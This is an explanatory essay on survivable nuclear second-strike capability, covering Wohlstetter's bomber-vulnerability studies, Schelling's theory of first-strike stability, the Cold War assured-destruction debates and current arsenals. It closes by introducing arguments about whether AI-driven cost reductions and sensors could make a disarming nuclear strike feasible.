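# Survivable Second-Strike Capability and Whether Competing AI Powers Could Have an Equivalent

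## What a second-strike capability is

A second-strike capability is a nuclear-armed state's ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing a first strike, the attack that opens a nuclear war. Strategists call a first strike a disarming strike when it aims to destroy or disable everything the victim could retaliate with. Targeting an enemy's weapons rather than its cities and industry is called counterforce.

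A second-strike capability matters because of deterrence, which means keeping an enemy from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A threat to retaliate deters only if the weapons behind it would survive the attack and still work. Many strategists think the assurance that each side could retaliate did more to stabilize the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union than any equality between their arsenals.

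Artificial intelligence raises two questions about second-strike capability. AI might help an attacker find the submarines and truck-borne missiles needed for retaliation. States, companies or AI systems competing over advanced AI might also want, or lack, a comparable means of retaliation that would survive an attempt to disarm them. Both questions depend on what a second strike requires, which American analysts worked out in the 1950s while studying the vulnerability of parked aircraft.

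### Bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s the United States planned to answer a possible Soviet invasion of Western Europe mainly with the Strategic Air Command, the part of its Air Force that flew nuclear bombers. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) describes the command's plan for 1956 to 1961. In a war or crisis, the bombers would fly from about 30 bases in the United States to some 70 overseas, most of them closer to Soviet territory. The Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked mainly for it, how to arrange these bases. In 1951 the job went to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had spent the previous decade in manufacturing and housing, and who at first thought it was a routine logistics problem.

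Wohlstetter and three colleagues compared possible bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from good entry points into Soviet airspace, from sources of supply and from Soviet airfields. The last of these counted heavily against bases near the Soviet Union, which saved fuel but were within reach of many more Soviet aircraft and would have much less warning of an attack. In 1953 the group recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign airfields mostly for refuelling, and by the end of that year the Air Force had agreed.

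Their next study, finished in 1956, examined what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked the bombers themselves. American planners had assumed a huge raid on cities and factories, which radar would detect in good time. Wohlstetter's group considered a small force flying low around the radar line to strike the airfields. The Strategic Air Command needed hours, and sometimes days, to bring crews, aircraft and bombs together. Its aircraft were concentrated on too few bases, and its shelters could not withstand even a near miss. An attack could therefore destroy the force that was supposed to deter it. The group coined the terms "first strike" and "second strike" to describe this problem. They did not think a Soviet attack was imminent, but they worried that a government that saw the weakness might risk one in an extreme crisis.

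Wohlstetter (1958) pointed out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready to fight at any moment. Wohlstetter also calculated that in an attack by ten thousand missiles on ten bombers, each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if the ten stood at separate places in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, but he had assumed that the bombs would arrive.

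Strategists disagreed from the start about how much damage counts as "unacceptable". Advocates of "minimum deterrence" held that a small force able to kill some ten million people would be enough. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, answered that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War and had recovered. They argued that a government deciding whether to attack compares the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting. If Soviet leaders thought an American first strike was coming and would kill 150 million of their people, they might accept ten million dead as the smaller loss. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that the threatened death toll had to be many times ten million, though they admitted that no exact line exists. Wohlstetter's precedent was Japan, whose leaders in 1941 expected a slow defeat if they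 waited and attacked Pearl Harbor as the smaller risk.

In a 1962 reply that Zarate and Sokolski quote, the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett doubted that Wohlstetter had ever imagined himself making the decision he thought sane for the Soviets. No experiment can settle what a frightened government would tolerate. But the disagreement doesn't change the core of the definition, since even a small threat deters only if the retaliating weapons reach their targets.

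### Six hurdles for a retaliating force

Wohlstetter's lasting contribution was to break the task of striking second into six steps, all of which a force must complete. He tested the weapons of his day against each one.

1. Run steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. Missiles that toured European roads in truck convoys would be hard to hit, but allied governments would have to live with the risk of an accident every day.
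2. Survive the attack. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile did well here, because they moved and stayed out of sight. Bombers on alert at an airfield did badly against missiles fired from the sea, which gave almost no warning.
3. Decide to retaliate and pass on the order. Here the submarines were in trouble, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. In their restatement of the list, Zarate and Sokolski add that the victim must also identify the attacker.
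4. Reach enemy territory. Most American bombers of the early 1960s could not fly from the United States to their targets and back without tanker aircraft or a landing overseas.
5. Penetrate the enemy's defences. Polaris and Minuteman, a new land-based missile, were small so that they would be easy to move or disperse, and small missiles had less room for decoys and jammers.
6. Destroy the target. By Wohlstetter's estimate, five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. With good blast shelters the attacker would need about 60, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than a thousand.

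A force must meet all six requirements, and designing a weapon to meet one often makes it worse at another. Mobility helps a launcher survive but makes it harder to reach with an order. Elaborate protection costs money, which leaves fewer weapons to get through the enemy's defences.

Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. In a hypothetical case, a state has 100 weapons, the number that peacetime cost and safety allow, and each has a 90% chance of clearing each of the five remaining hurdles. About 59 would clear all five. If the chance at just one hurdle fell to 10%, fewer than seven would. The order to fire is different because many weapons may depend on the same message. If it never arrives, all of those weapons fail, even if they survived the attack.

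### Four ways to survive, and who relies on them

Survival has received the most attention. States make their weapons survivable by hiding, moving, hardening or duplicating them, and most states combine several of these methods.

A missile submarine is a nuclear-powered boat that carries ballistic missiles and survives by hiding. It can stay submerged for months, and a hunter has to detect it by faint sounds or other traces in a very large ocean. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that the first states to adopt these submarines valued them because they were nearly invulnerable to surprise attack. Britain relies on them for its entire nuclear arsenal. It has four, one of them always in overhaul, and keeps at least one on patrol at all times with about 40 warheads. After a surprise attack,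 that one submarine may be all Britain has left, since a submarine in port is as easy to find as a parked bomber. The arrangement is also hard to sustain in peacetime. British patrols have reportedly lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, as maintenance on the ageing boats has run late.

Russia and China keep part of their forces moving on land. A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries, hides and fires a missile, so it may no longer be where a satellite saw it the day before. Russia's mobile force uses the Yars missile and some older Topol-Ms. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least five of Russia's road-mobile divisions also have a laser called Peresvet, which may be meant to blind spy satellites while the launchers move. China has roughly 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles.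 It also has shorter-range mobile missiles, some of them nuclear.

Hardening means building something to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. In the mid-1950s engineers supposed that no structure could take more than 30 or 40 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with Wohlstetter's group, then designed an underground missile silo to withstand 200. The United States now keeps 400 single-warhead Minuteman missiles in silos. Silos cannot be hidden, so their safety depends on the attacker's missiles being too inaccurate or too few to destroy them. Missiles with several separately aimed warheads weaken that protection because one missile can threaten up to ten silos.

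States with silos therefore have a reason to fire early. Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. Russian and American silo missiles can launch within minutes, and the US Defense Department believes China is building towards the same posture, with satellites that can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds. Launch on warning keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it is not strictly a second strike, because the state has not yet been hit and may be reacting to a false alarm.

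Duplicating means having enough weapons, in enough places and of enough kinds, that some survive an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the United States has kept a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers since the early 1960s. A method of attack that works against silos does not work against submarines at sea. China duplicates its silos. It has about 320 for one type of missile and, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, about 150 warheads for them, so an attacker who cannot tell which silos are full has to aim at them all.

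Protecting a force by numbers alone is expensive, though. Wohlstetter estimated that an enemy missile costing $16 million could destroy a bomber squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one.

Bombers remain the easiest of these weapons to hit at their bases. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, cutting the fleet from about 67 to about 60. Over that year, Russia spread many of its bombers across more airfields.

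Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The figures are based on less official data than before because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

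| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads | What carries them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Submarines, silos, aircraft |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Submarines, silos, mobile launchers, aircraft |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, aircraft |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | Submarines, aircraft |
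| Britain | 120 | 225 | 225 | Submarines |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, probably submarines |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Land-based missiles |

The zeros and the small Chinese and Indian figures reflect the practice of storing most warheads apart from their missiles. This lowers the risk of an accident or unauthorised launch, but an attacker can then target a few depots, and the owner has more to do before it can retaliate.

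### Three ways to defeat a second strike

An attacker can try to prevent retaliation by finding and destroying the victim's weapons, blocking the order to fire, or intercepting what the victim launches. These threaten survival, communication and penetration, respectively.

An attacker with enough accurate warheads can destroy missiles in silos, but has to find a submarine or a missile truck before destroying it. Wohlstetter and Rowen warned in 1959 that keeping weapons in motion "does not end the game". An enemy might track a moving launcher and destroy it before it fired, or wait until its first missile gave away its position and destroy it before it could fire the rest.

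An attacker could try to block the order to retaliate by striking nuclear command and control, which includes the warning sensors, the people who decide and the links that carry their decision. Kristensen and colleagues write that probably only three Russian officials have the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and that President Putin's order needs the signature of one of the other two. An attacker would have few people to kill or isolate, and Russia has prepared for that. One missile regiment, at Yurya, appears to carry no nuclear warheads, and its missiles serve as a backup transmitter of launch codes. Under Russia's 2024 deterrence policy, the conditions for using nuclear weapons also include an attack on critical infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response.

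Missile defence is meant to intercept missiles after launch. Russian leaders have long believed that the American system could in time undermine their ability to retaliate, which is one reason they are building new missiles. A defence that a full salvo would overwhelm can be much more effective against the missiles that survive a first strike, because, as Wohlstetter and Rowen noted, missiles that arrive one at a time with few decoys are easier to shoot down. An attacker can therefore combine the methods without perfecting any of them. If it destroys 90 of 100 missiles on the ground and intercepts eight of the remaining ten, two get through. Whether two are enough to deter the attacker depends on how much damage it considers unacceptable.

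## Why assured retaliation, not equal numbers, steadied the nuclear rivalry

In the late 1950s most Western commentators believed that the nuclear balance was stable because each side could destroy the other, so neither would dare to start a war. People quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* against this belief. He also objected to Washington's response to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, which was to speed up its bomber and missile programmes to match or outdo Soviet ones. He pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground, so a peacetime count of weapons includes those that would not survive the first hour of a war.

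### The advantage of shooting first

The economist Thomas Schelling turned this into a general account of why some balances hold. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared two situations. In one, either side can destroy the other if it moves first. In the other, each side can destroy the other no matter who moves first. The arsenals could be the same size in both.

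Thomas Schelling illustrated the point with the gunfight in a Western. The revolver let either man kill the other, but it did not guarantee that both would die. Each man had a reason to draw early, and knowing that his opponent did too gave him another. The survivor could honestly say that he had shot, in self-defence, a man who was about to shoot him in self-defence. If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other would.

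So the danger comes from fear as much as from greed. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still end up at war out of fear. A small initial chance of attack might grow as each side allowed for the other's fear, and then for the other's fear of its own fear. First-strike stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. RAND analysts treated it as the probability that nobody launches a large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland during, say, the next hundred years.

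American officials were reasoning along the same lines. *Stability* (McRae, Lowry and Harrison, 1958), a top-secret paper for delegates to a conference on surprise attack, considered an attack by each superpower on the other. It asked whether each attack would critically damage the victim and whether the attacker would suffer critical damage in return. The worst case was one in which both states could attack successfully at a tolerable cost, because each would be tempted to attack and would know that the other was too. The paper concluded that fewer than 100 of the coming generation of Soviet missiles could destroy the United States beyond hope of recovery if they reached their targets. Without nearly perfect arms controls or an effective missile defence, it judged, the best stability available was one based on fear of mutual annihilation.

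The need for assured retaliation reverses some ordinary judgments about weapons. A defence with an even chance of stopping a hydrogen bomb would be poor protection for Chicago, but around missiles it might save enough of them to retaliate. A weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles gives its owner a reason to fire first, while one that can kill only civilians does not. Schelling thought the US Navy had to look for ways of detecting submarines but should hope that no such method existed. He thought Americans might be better off if Soviet submarines were as safe as their own, since a government that does not fear for its retaliatory force has less reason to use it in a hurry.

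In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in *Daedalus* in 1960, Schelling applied the same test to arms control. A measure is good if it reduces the advantage of striking first, which cannot be judged by whether it leaves more weapons or fewer. Reconnaissance satellites might warn a defender or pick out targets for an attacker, and whether they made a first strike more or less attractive could change within a year. The two sides would share an interest in measures that reduce the advantage of striking first even if they did not trust each other at all.

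The political scientist Robert Jervis extended the argument from weapons to politics, most fully in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. Before 1945 a state could protect its people by defeating the enemy's army. Once both sides have a secure second strike, neither can do that, so a lead in warheads gives little advantage. Jervis expected peace between the superpowers and few serious crises. He also expected the status quo to be favoured, because a state defending what it has usually cares more about it than the state trying to take it.

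### The attacker's sum

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the core of the argument into one line, as a foil for a model of the race to build advanced AI. A government is considering a disarming strike. With probability p, the strike destroys everything the victim could retaliate with, and the attacker wins a prize worth V. With probability 1 − p, the victim retaliates and does damage D. The attack costs I either way. Holding back counts as zero. The attack is then worth pV − (1 − p)D − I, and it pays only if

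V > [I + (1 − p)D] / p

Let D, the attacker's loss if the victim retaliates, be 100 in whatever units its government uses to value its main cities, and assume the attack brings no other losses. If p, the chance that the attack disarms the victim, is 0.99, a prize worth about 1 is enough to justify attacking. The prize has to be worth about 11 if p is 0.9, 100 if p is 0.5, and 900 if p is 0.1. A victim that would be disarmed nine times out of ten has a poor force by any ordinary standard, yet attacking it requires a prize about eleven times as large as attacking a victim that would be disarmed 99 times in 100.

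The formula does not include either side's number of warheads or the ratio between them. These matter only if they change p or D, which is why Schelling could write that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving.

Suppose two states each have 1,000 warheads, all kept at ten air bases whose locations the other side knows. The attacker sends five warheads to each base, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying it. If the misses are independent, a given base survives about three times in 10,000, and the attacker destroys all ten more than 99.6% of the time. At those odds, a gain worth about 0.3% of the loss from retaliation would justify the attack, and the attacker would still have 950 warheads. The other government can make the same calculation, so each state has good reason to fear waiting even though their arsenals are equal.

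Now suppose one state has 3,000 warheads and the other has 300, of which 30 would survive any attack by the larger state. The larger state leads by ten to one before it attacks and by far more afterwards, but it has almost no chance of escaping retaliation. Thirty warheads would do less damage than 300, but even if they did only 40 units of damage instead of 100, and the attacker had a one-in-ten chance of stopping all of them, the prize would have to be worth 360 units to justify an attack. The smaller state cannot disarm the larger one either, unless the 3,000 warheads sit on a few bases. The balance is stable although the arsenals are very unequal.

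The formula leaves out two things that mattered to the early strategists, one of which is timing. Wohlstetter warned against taking comfort from uncertainty, because a defender's uncertainty is not the same as an attacker's. The attacker can watch how the defending force performs month by month and choose when to strike. The relevant p is therefore the highest value it ever reaches, and its value on an average day can be misleading.

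The other is fear of being attacked. The formula sets the value of waiting at zero, which assumes that a state that holds its fire will be left in peace. If waiting carries an expected loss W, the threshold falls to [I + (1 − p)D − W] / p. Suppose p is 0.9 and the leaders see a one-in-five chance that the enemy is about to strike and do 100 units of damage. Then W is 20 and the expected damage from retaliation is 10, so attacking looks better than waiting even with no prize. At p = 0.5, the same leaders would still need a prize worth 60. A survivable force on one side therefore weakens the other side's incentive to attack out of fear as well as for gain. If both forces are survivable, W is small too, because neither government has much reason to expect an attack.

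Absolute numbers still matter because an attacking missile may fail to destroy its target. Schelling assumed that a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200, or one per target. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy three quarters of them, which takes two missiles per target, or more than 800. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs three per target, or more than 2,400. The larger the forces, the larger the lead an attacker needs, so a limit on missiles might be safer if it were set high. Schelling warned that this example was greatly simplified and a weak argument for arms races.

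The stability of equal numbers also depends on each missile carrying one warhead. If two sides each have 800 missiles that carry ten warheads apiece, either can fire 240 missiles to put 2,400 warheads on the other's 800 silos and keep 560 missiles in reserve.

### From American superiority to assured destruction

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university teaching note, dates American superiority to 1962–67 and mutual deterrence from 1968. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and a Soviet second strike would have been much weaker than a Soviet first strike.

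The note's measure of instability explains why this imbalance might have been fairly safe. Each side's penalty for waiting is the extra damage it would suffer if the enemy struck first instead of second, and instability is the product of the two penalties. Under American superiority, the United States had a large penalty because Soviet forces could do much more harm by striking first. The Soviet penalty was almost zero because American forces would devastate the country either way, so the product was also close to zero. Moscow had no reason to go first, so Washington had no Soviet attack to pre-empt. The measure does not cover the case described by the threshold formula, in which a government attacks because it wants something and expects to get away with it.

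American officials set their requirements in terms of striking second and did not treat their lead as a licence to attack. In his 1961 budget message, President Kennedy asked for enough retaliatory forces to survive a first strike, penetrate the enemy's defences and "inflict unacceptable loss" (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964). His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, called this requirement assured destruction. By 1968 he judged that the United States would deter the Soviet Union if it could absorb a surprise attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. When both sides can do this, the result is mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

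McNamara's criterion depended on the size of the Soviet arsenal only so far as Soviet weapons could destroy American ones. He could set a fixed level because the damage added by each further weapon falls off steeply. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), a declassified staff study, estimated what Soviet missiles would do to an undefended population of 210 million, on top of a 5,000-megaton attack on military targets. About half the population would survive if 100 reliable missiles were aimed at cities, and 30% would survive if 400 were, so quadrupling the missiles would kill about another fifth of the population.

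Before settling on assured destruction, the Pentagon examined the alternative of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack or retaliation. A staff study estimated how much shelters, missile interceptors and air defences would reduce that damage by 1970.

| US spending on defences | What it would buy | Americans surviving 400 missiles | Soviet missiles needed to kill half | Extra US cost per extra missile needed |
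|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Existing shelter only | 30% | 100 | – |
| $5.8 billion | Fallout shelters for everyone | 52% | 450 | $17 million |
| $15.1 billion | Shelters, and defence of 15 urban areas | 58% | 620 | $55 million |
| $23.2 billion | Shelters, and defence of 30 urban areas | 62% | 770 | $54 million |
| $35.9 billion | Shelters, and defence of 60 urban areas | 66% | 830 | $212 million |

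The last column divides the cost of each step by the number of missiles it would force the Soviet Union to add. Fallout shelters cost the least by this measure. Every later step cost at least three times as much per missile, and the last cost more than twelve times as much. Each new defended area saved fewer people than the one before, because an attacker who knows where the defences are can target undefended cities instead.

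In the same year Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, led a larger study for McNamara's research chief, Harold Brown. Kent describes it in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008). His team considered strikes on Soviet missiles and submarine hunting as well as shelters and air and missile defences, and allowed the Soviet attack to adapt to what the United States built. The cheapest mix that would keep 70% of Americans alive cost $28 billion, with $12.8 billion for missile defence, $6 billion for offensive forces, $5.2 billion for civil defence, and the rest for stopping bombers and submarines. If the Soviet Union bought more missiles, the United States would have to spend about two dollars for every Soviet dollar to hold survival at 70%, and probably six to hold it at 90%. The published report gave lower ratios, 0.8 and 1.7, because it used the official exchange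 rate for the rouble, but Kent's team briefed McNamara on the revised, higher ones.

McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race. Critics would also point out that 70% survival meant some 60 million dead. He proposed negotiating limits on nationwide defences instead, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. According to Kent, the Pentagon's main planning document for 1964 no longer listed limiting damage as a strategic objective.

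Kent's finding that offence was cheaper than defence explains why an assured second strike could last once both sides had one. Offence was also cheaper in Wohlstetter's calculations of the 1950s, but it made the balance dangerous then because the targets were parked bombers. Once submarines and hardened silos could survive an attack, cheap offence helped the side retaliating. That advantage depended on 1960s prices. If finding and destroying weapons became cheaper than hiding them, an assured second strike would be harder to maintain.

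China is the clearest case of a state that declined to compete on numbers. It tested its first weapon in 1964 and for decades kept at most a few hundred warheads, while the superpowers had tens of thousands between them. Even after its recent growth, its stockpile is a sixth of the American one. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, but no state has ever attacked China with nuclear weapons. The case is weaker evidence for assured retaliation than it appears, because strategists still dispute how much of that small force would have survived an American strike. For much of that time, American doubt about destroying every missile may have protected China. Even with a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, most prizes would be too small to justify a strike.

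### The case against the nuclear revolution

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenge Jervis's theory. They call it arguably the dominant model of what nuclear weapons do in international politics, but think it fails to describe how nuclear powers behave. If a secure second strike had settled matters, the superpowers could have stopped racing once they had one. Instead they kept racing and worked for decades to escape the stalemate. Lieber and Press conclude that mutual vulnerability is neither automatic nor permanent, and they argue that new sensors are making it easier to undo.

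Plenty of evidence shows that the competition continued. The US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines at sea and tapped Soviet undersea communications, and the United States also appears to have developed electronic techniques to disable the Soviet command system. While Kent's study was persuading McNamara to give up on limiting damage, Kent was persuading Brown and Alain Enthoven, the chief systems analyst, to plan for one American warhead on every Soviet silo instead of none. He thought this worthwhile even if four-fifths of the silos were empty by the time the warheads arrived. Limiting damage was dropped as an objective from one planning document, but an official American policy statement quoted in Global Security Review lists it as an aim that US nuclear policy has "for decades" consistently included.

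Schelling noted in 1960 that two invulnerable forces might cancel each other out. This was a problem for the United States, which wanted to use the threat of nuclear war to protect its allies as well as itself. A Soviet government sure of its second strike might doubt that Washington would accept its own destruction to defend Berlin. Schelling answered that limited nuclear reprisals could become more credible when neither side feared that a small strike was the start of a disarming one. He admitted that such reprisals might be harder to keep limited than a local war.

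The two camps debated the case of China in an exchange of letters in *International Security* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017). Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter had argued in the same journal in 2016 that the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack. The Belfer Center's summary of their case, *Forgoing U.S. Damage-Limitation against China's Nuclear Weapons*, says space-based radar and missile defence are unlikely to preserve that ability if China takes sensible countermeasures.

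Brendan Green and Austin Long replied that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks. Each step raises the danger of losing control, and the side that can bear more danger prevails. A state that would come out of a nuclear war as "a functioning, if brutalized, society" can bear more than one that would not survive. Even an uncertain advantage can help, as long as the opponent believes the stronger side might gamble in desperation. Matthew Kroenig added that saving more lives always matters, so any reduction in damage has value. He accepted that China would keep some ability to retaliate, but thought the United States could live with that and stay superior. As evidence that superiority matters, he wrote that no nuclear-armed state had ever made a military threat to force concessions from a nuclear power with a superior arsenal.

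Glaser and Fetter agreed that unequal vulnerability can shift a bargain, but argued that the shift is small if the stronger side would still suffer enormous losses. Survivors in a ruined country might face famine and disease, so a saved life would be worth less than in today's United States. Preserving the U.S. advantage could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade, as insurance against a very unlikely war. The effort could also make that war more likely by worsening relations and giving Chinese leaders a reason to use their missiles before losing them. They added that Kroenig could not use the theory of the nuclear revolution to defend superiority, because MAD by definition means that neither side can meaningfully limit damage.

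Green and Long thought Glaser and Fetter had contradicted themselves. They reasoned that if fear of American reprisals already deters China from a limited nuclear strike, making its missiles a little more vulnerable should not push it into one. Glaser and Fetter answered that deterrence might hold in most cases and fail in a few. In those few, a government that feared for its missiles would escalate sooner, leaving less time to end the war. That seems right, because a measure can do little to prevent the usual kind of crisis and still make the rare, desperate kind worse.

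Simple arithmetic helps to judge how much nuclear superiority could be worth. A state should accept a risk r of all-out war only if the prize is worth more to it than r × D, where D is the loss it would suffer in that war. If each side values a disputed territory at 5 and would lose 100 in a war, each will run a risk of up to 5%. If one side cuts its expected loss to 70, it will run a risk of about 7%, so Kroenig is correct that partial protection gives some advantage. But if the other side values the territory twice as much, it will run a risk of up to 10% and win the contest. Superiority can decide a crisis when both governments care equally about the prize, and an arsenal that cut expected losses by 90% would matter far more than one that cut them by 30%. Over Taiwan, where Chinese leaders probably care more than American ones, a modest advantage would not be enough. Green and Long themselves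 expect military and technical factors to matter only at the margins of the relationship.

Jervis had already responded to evidence of continued competition in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He agreed that American planners kept looking for a way out of vulnerability, but argued that they could not find one and were wrong to try. This defends the theory as advice, since governments can ignore good advice, but it is a weaker defence of the theory as a prediction. If restraint confirms the theory and arms racing only shows that leaders misunderstood it, nothing a government does could count against it.

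### How far the record can test the claim

Avoiding nuclear war did not depend on equal numbers of weapons. The two superpowers avoided it while the United States was far ahead and after the Soviet Union caught up, and China avoided it while far behind both.

The same record gives weaker support to the stronger claim that assured retaliation kept the peace. The teaching note dates mutual deterrence only from 1968. It followed an American monopoly, a "delicate balance" from 1953 to 1961, when both sides had strong reasons to strike first, and then American superiority. Neither side used a nuclear weapon against the other in any of these periods, including the delicate balance, which should have been the most dangerous. Leaders may have held back because they feared even a few surviving bombs, in which case retaliation mattered well before it was assured. Or they may never have wanted anything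 badly enough to fight a great war for it, so that V was always small. Because no attack happened, the record can't show which explanation is right.

Crises offer more cases than wars do, but still few, and scholars disagree about how to classify them. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019), Green and Long agree with Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald that nuclear crises differ in kind, but classify them differently. With so few cases, recoding one or two can change a statistical result. Kroenig's observation that no nuclear state has tried to coerce a superior one has the same weakness, because such threats would be rare even if superiority did not matter. Glaser and Fetter concede that the size of the effect depends on leaders' perceptions and on the likelihood of particular scenarios, which are hard to estimate, and that analysts can reasonably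 disagree.

A long peace is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the chance of a nuclear war between the two powers had been 4% every year since, the chance of getting through 75 years without one would have been under 5%, so the record makes a risk that high unlikely. At 1% a year, the chance would have been about 47%. The peace so far is therefore compatible with a 1% annual risk, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not over RAND's period of a hundred years.

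## Three views on whether AI will end nuclear retaliation

A state has an assured second strike only while protecting its nuclear weapons is easier than finding and destroying them. Some writers expect AI to reverse that and make a disarming strike possible. Others think retaliation will survive, because an attacker would have to succeed against every weapon in an operation it could never rehearse. A third group takes a middle position, that an arsenal gives its owner time, but only a state with advanced AI of its own can use that time well.

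### Better aim, better sensors, cheaper weapons

In 2017, Lieber and Press argued that nuclear arsenals had become more vulnerable, without relying much on AI. They summarise their article "The New Era of Counterforce" in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, that new sensors have made concealment less effective, and that numbers offer less protection because arsenals have shrunk since the end of the Cold War.

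In 1985 a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90%. If an attacker sent two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead hit or missed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and about two at the 2017 odds.

Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile missiles is still a major challenge, but think better satellites, drones and ground sensors are making it easier. They conclude that strong nuclear states can still protect their forces, while weaker ones will struggle to. They doubt that American restraint would achieve much, since the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are the ones a modern army needs for conventional war. In a talk also called *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber suggested that the trend helps explain why nuclear powers have kept competing,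 which Jervis had attributed to bad strategy.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists six things an attacker must do at once: beat launch on warning, sink the submarines, hit the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever the victim still fires, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that all six are physically possible and that cost has been the obstacle.

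His example is missile defence. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles, a harsher version of the problem Kent found in the 1960s. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork for one side only, that side's interceptors might cost $100,000 while its enemy's missiles still cost $1 million. Building more interceptors would then make sense.

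Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%, and most of both is desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

The savings in these accounts are smaller than the argument needs. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the remaining costs would still be 31–51% of the original total, so rockets would become two or three times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in cost by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor in his example down to the price of the missile. The $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold fall. AI would also lower suppliers' prices, which include design work, and could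 save more on military equipment, which involves more paperwork than commercial rockets. Those savings might bring the total reduction to tenfold. A hundredfold reduction would probably also require automated factories, and Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on robotics.

In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes a surprise strike in peacetime as the most feasible attack. The attacker would already know the locations of silos, bombers, parked launchers and submarines in port, and would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, but he estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a reply. Interceptors, including about 100,000 in orbit, would shoot down whatever the surviving forces launched. More accurate missiles could carry much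 smaller warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to consider the attack.

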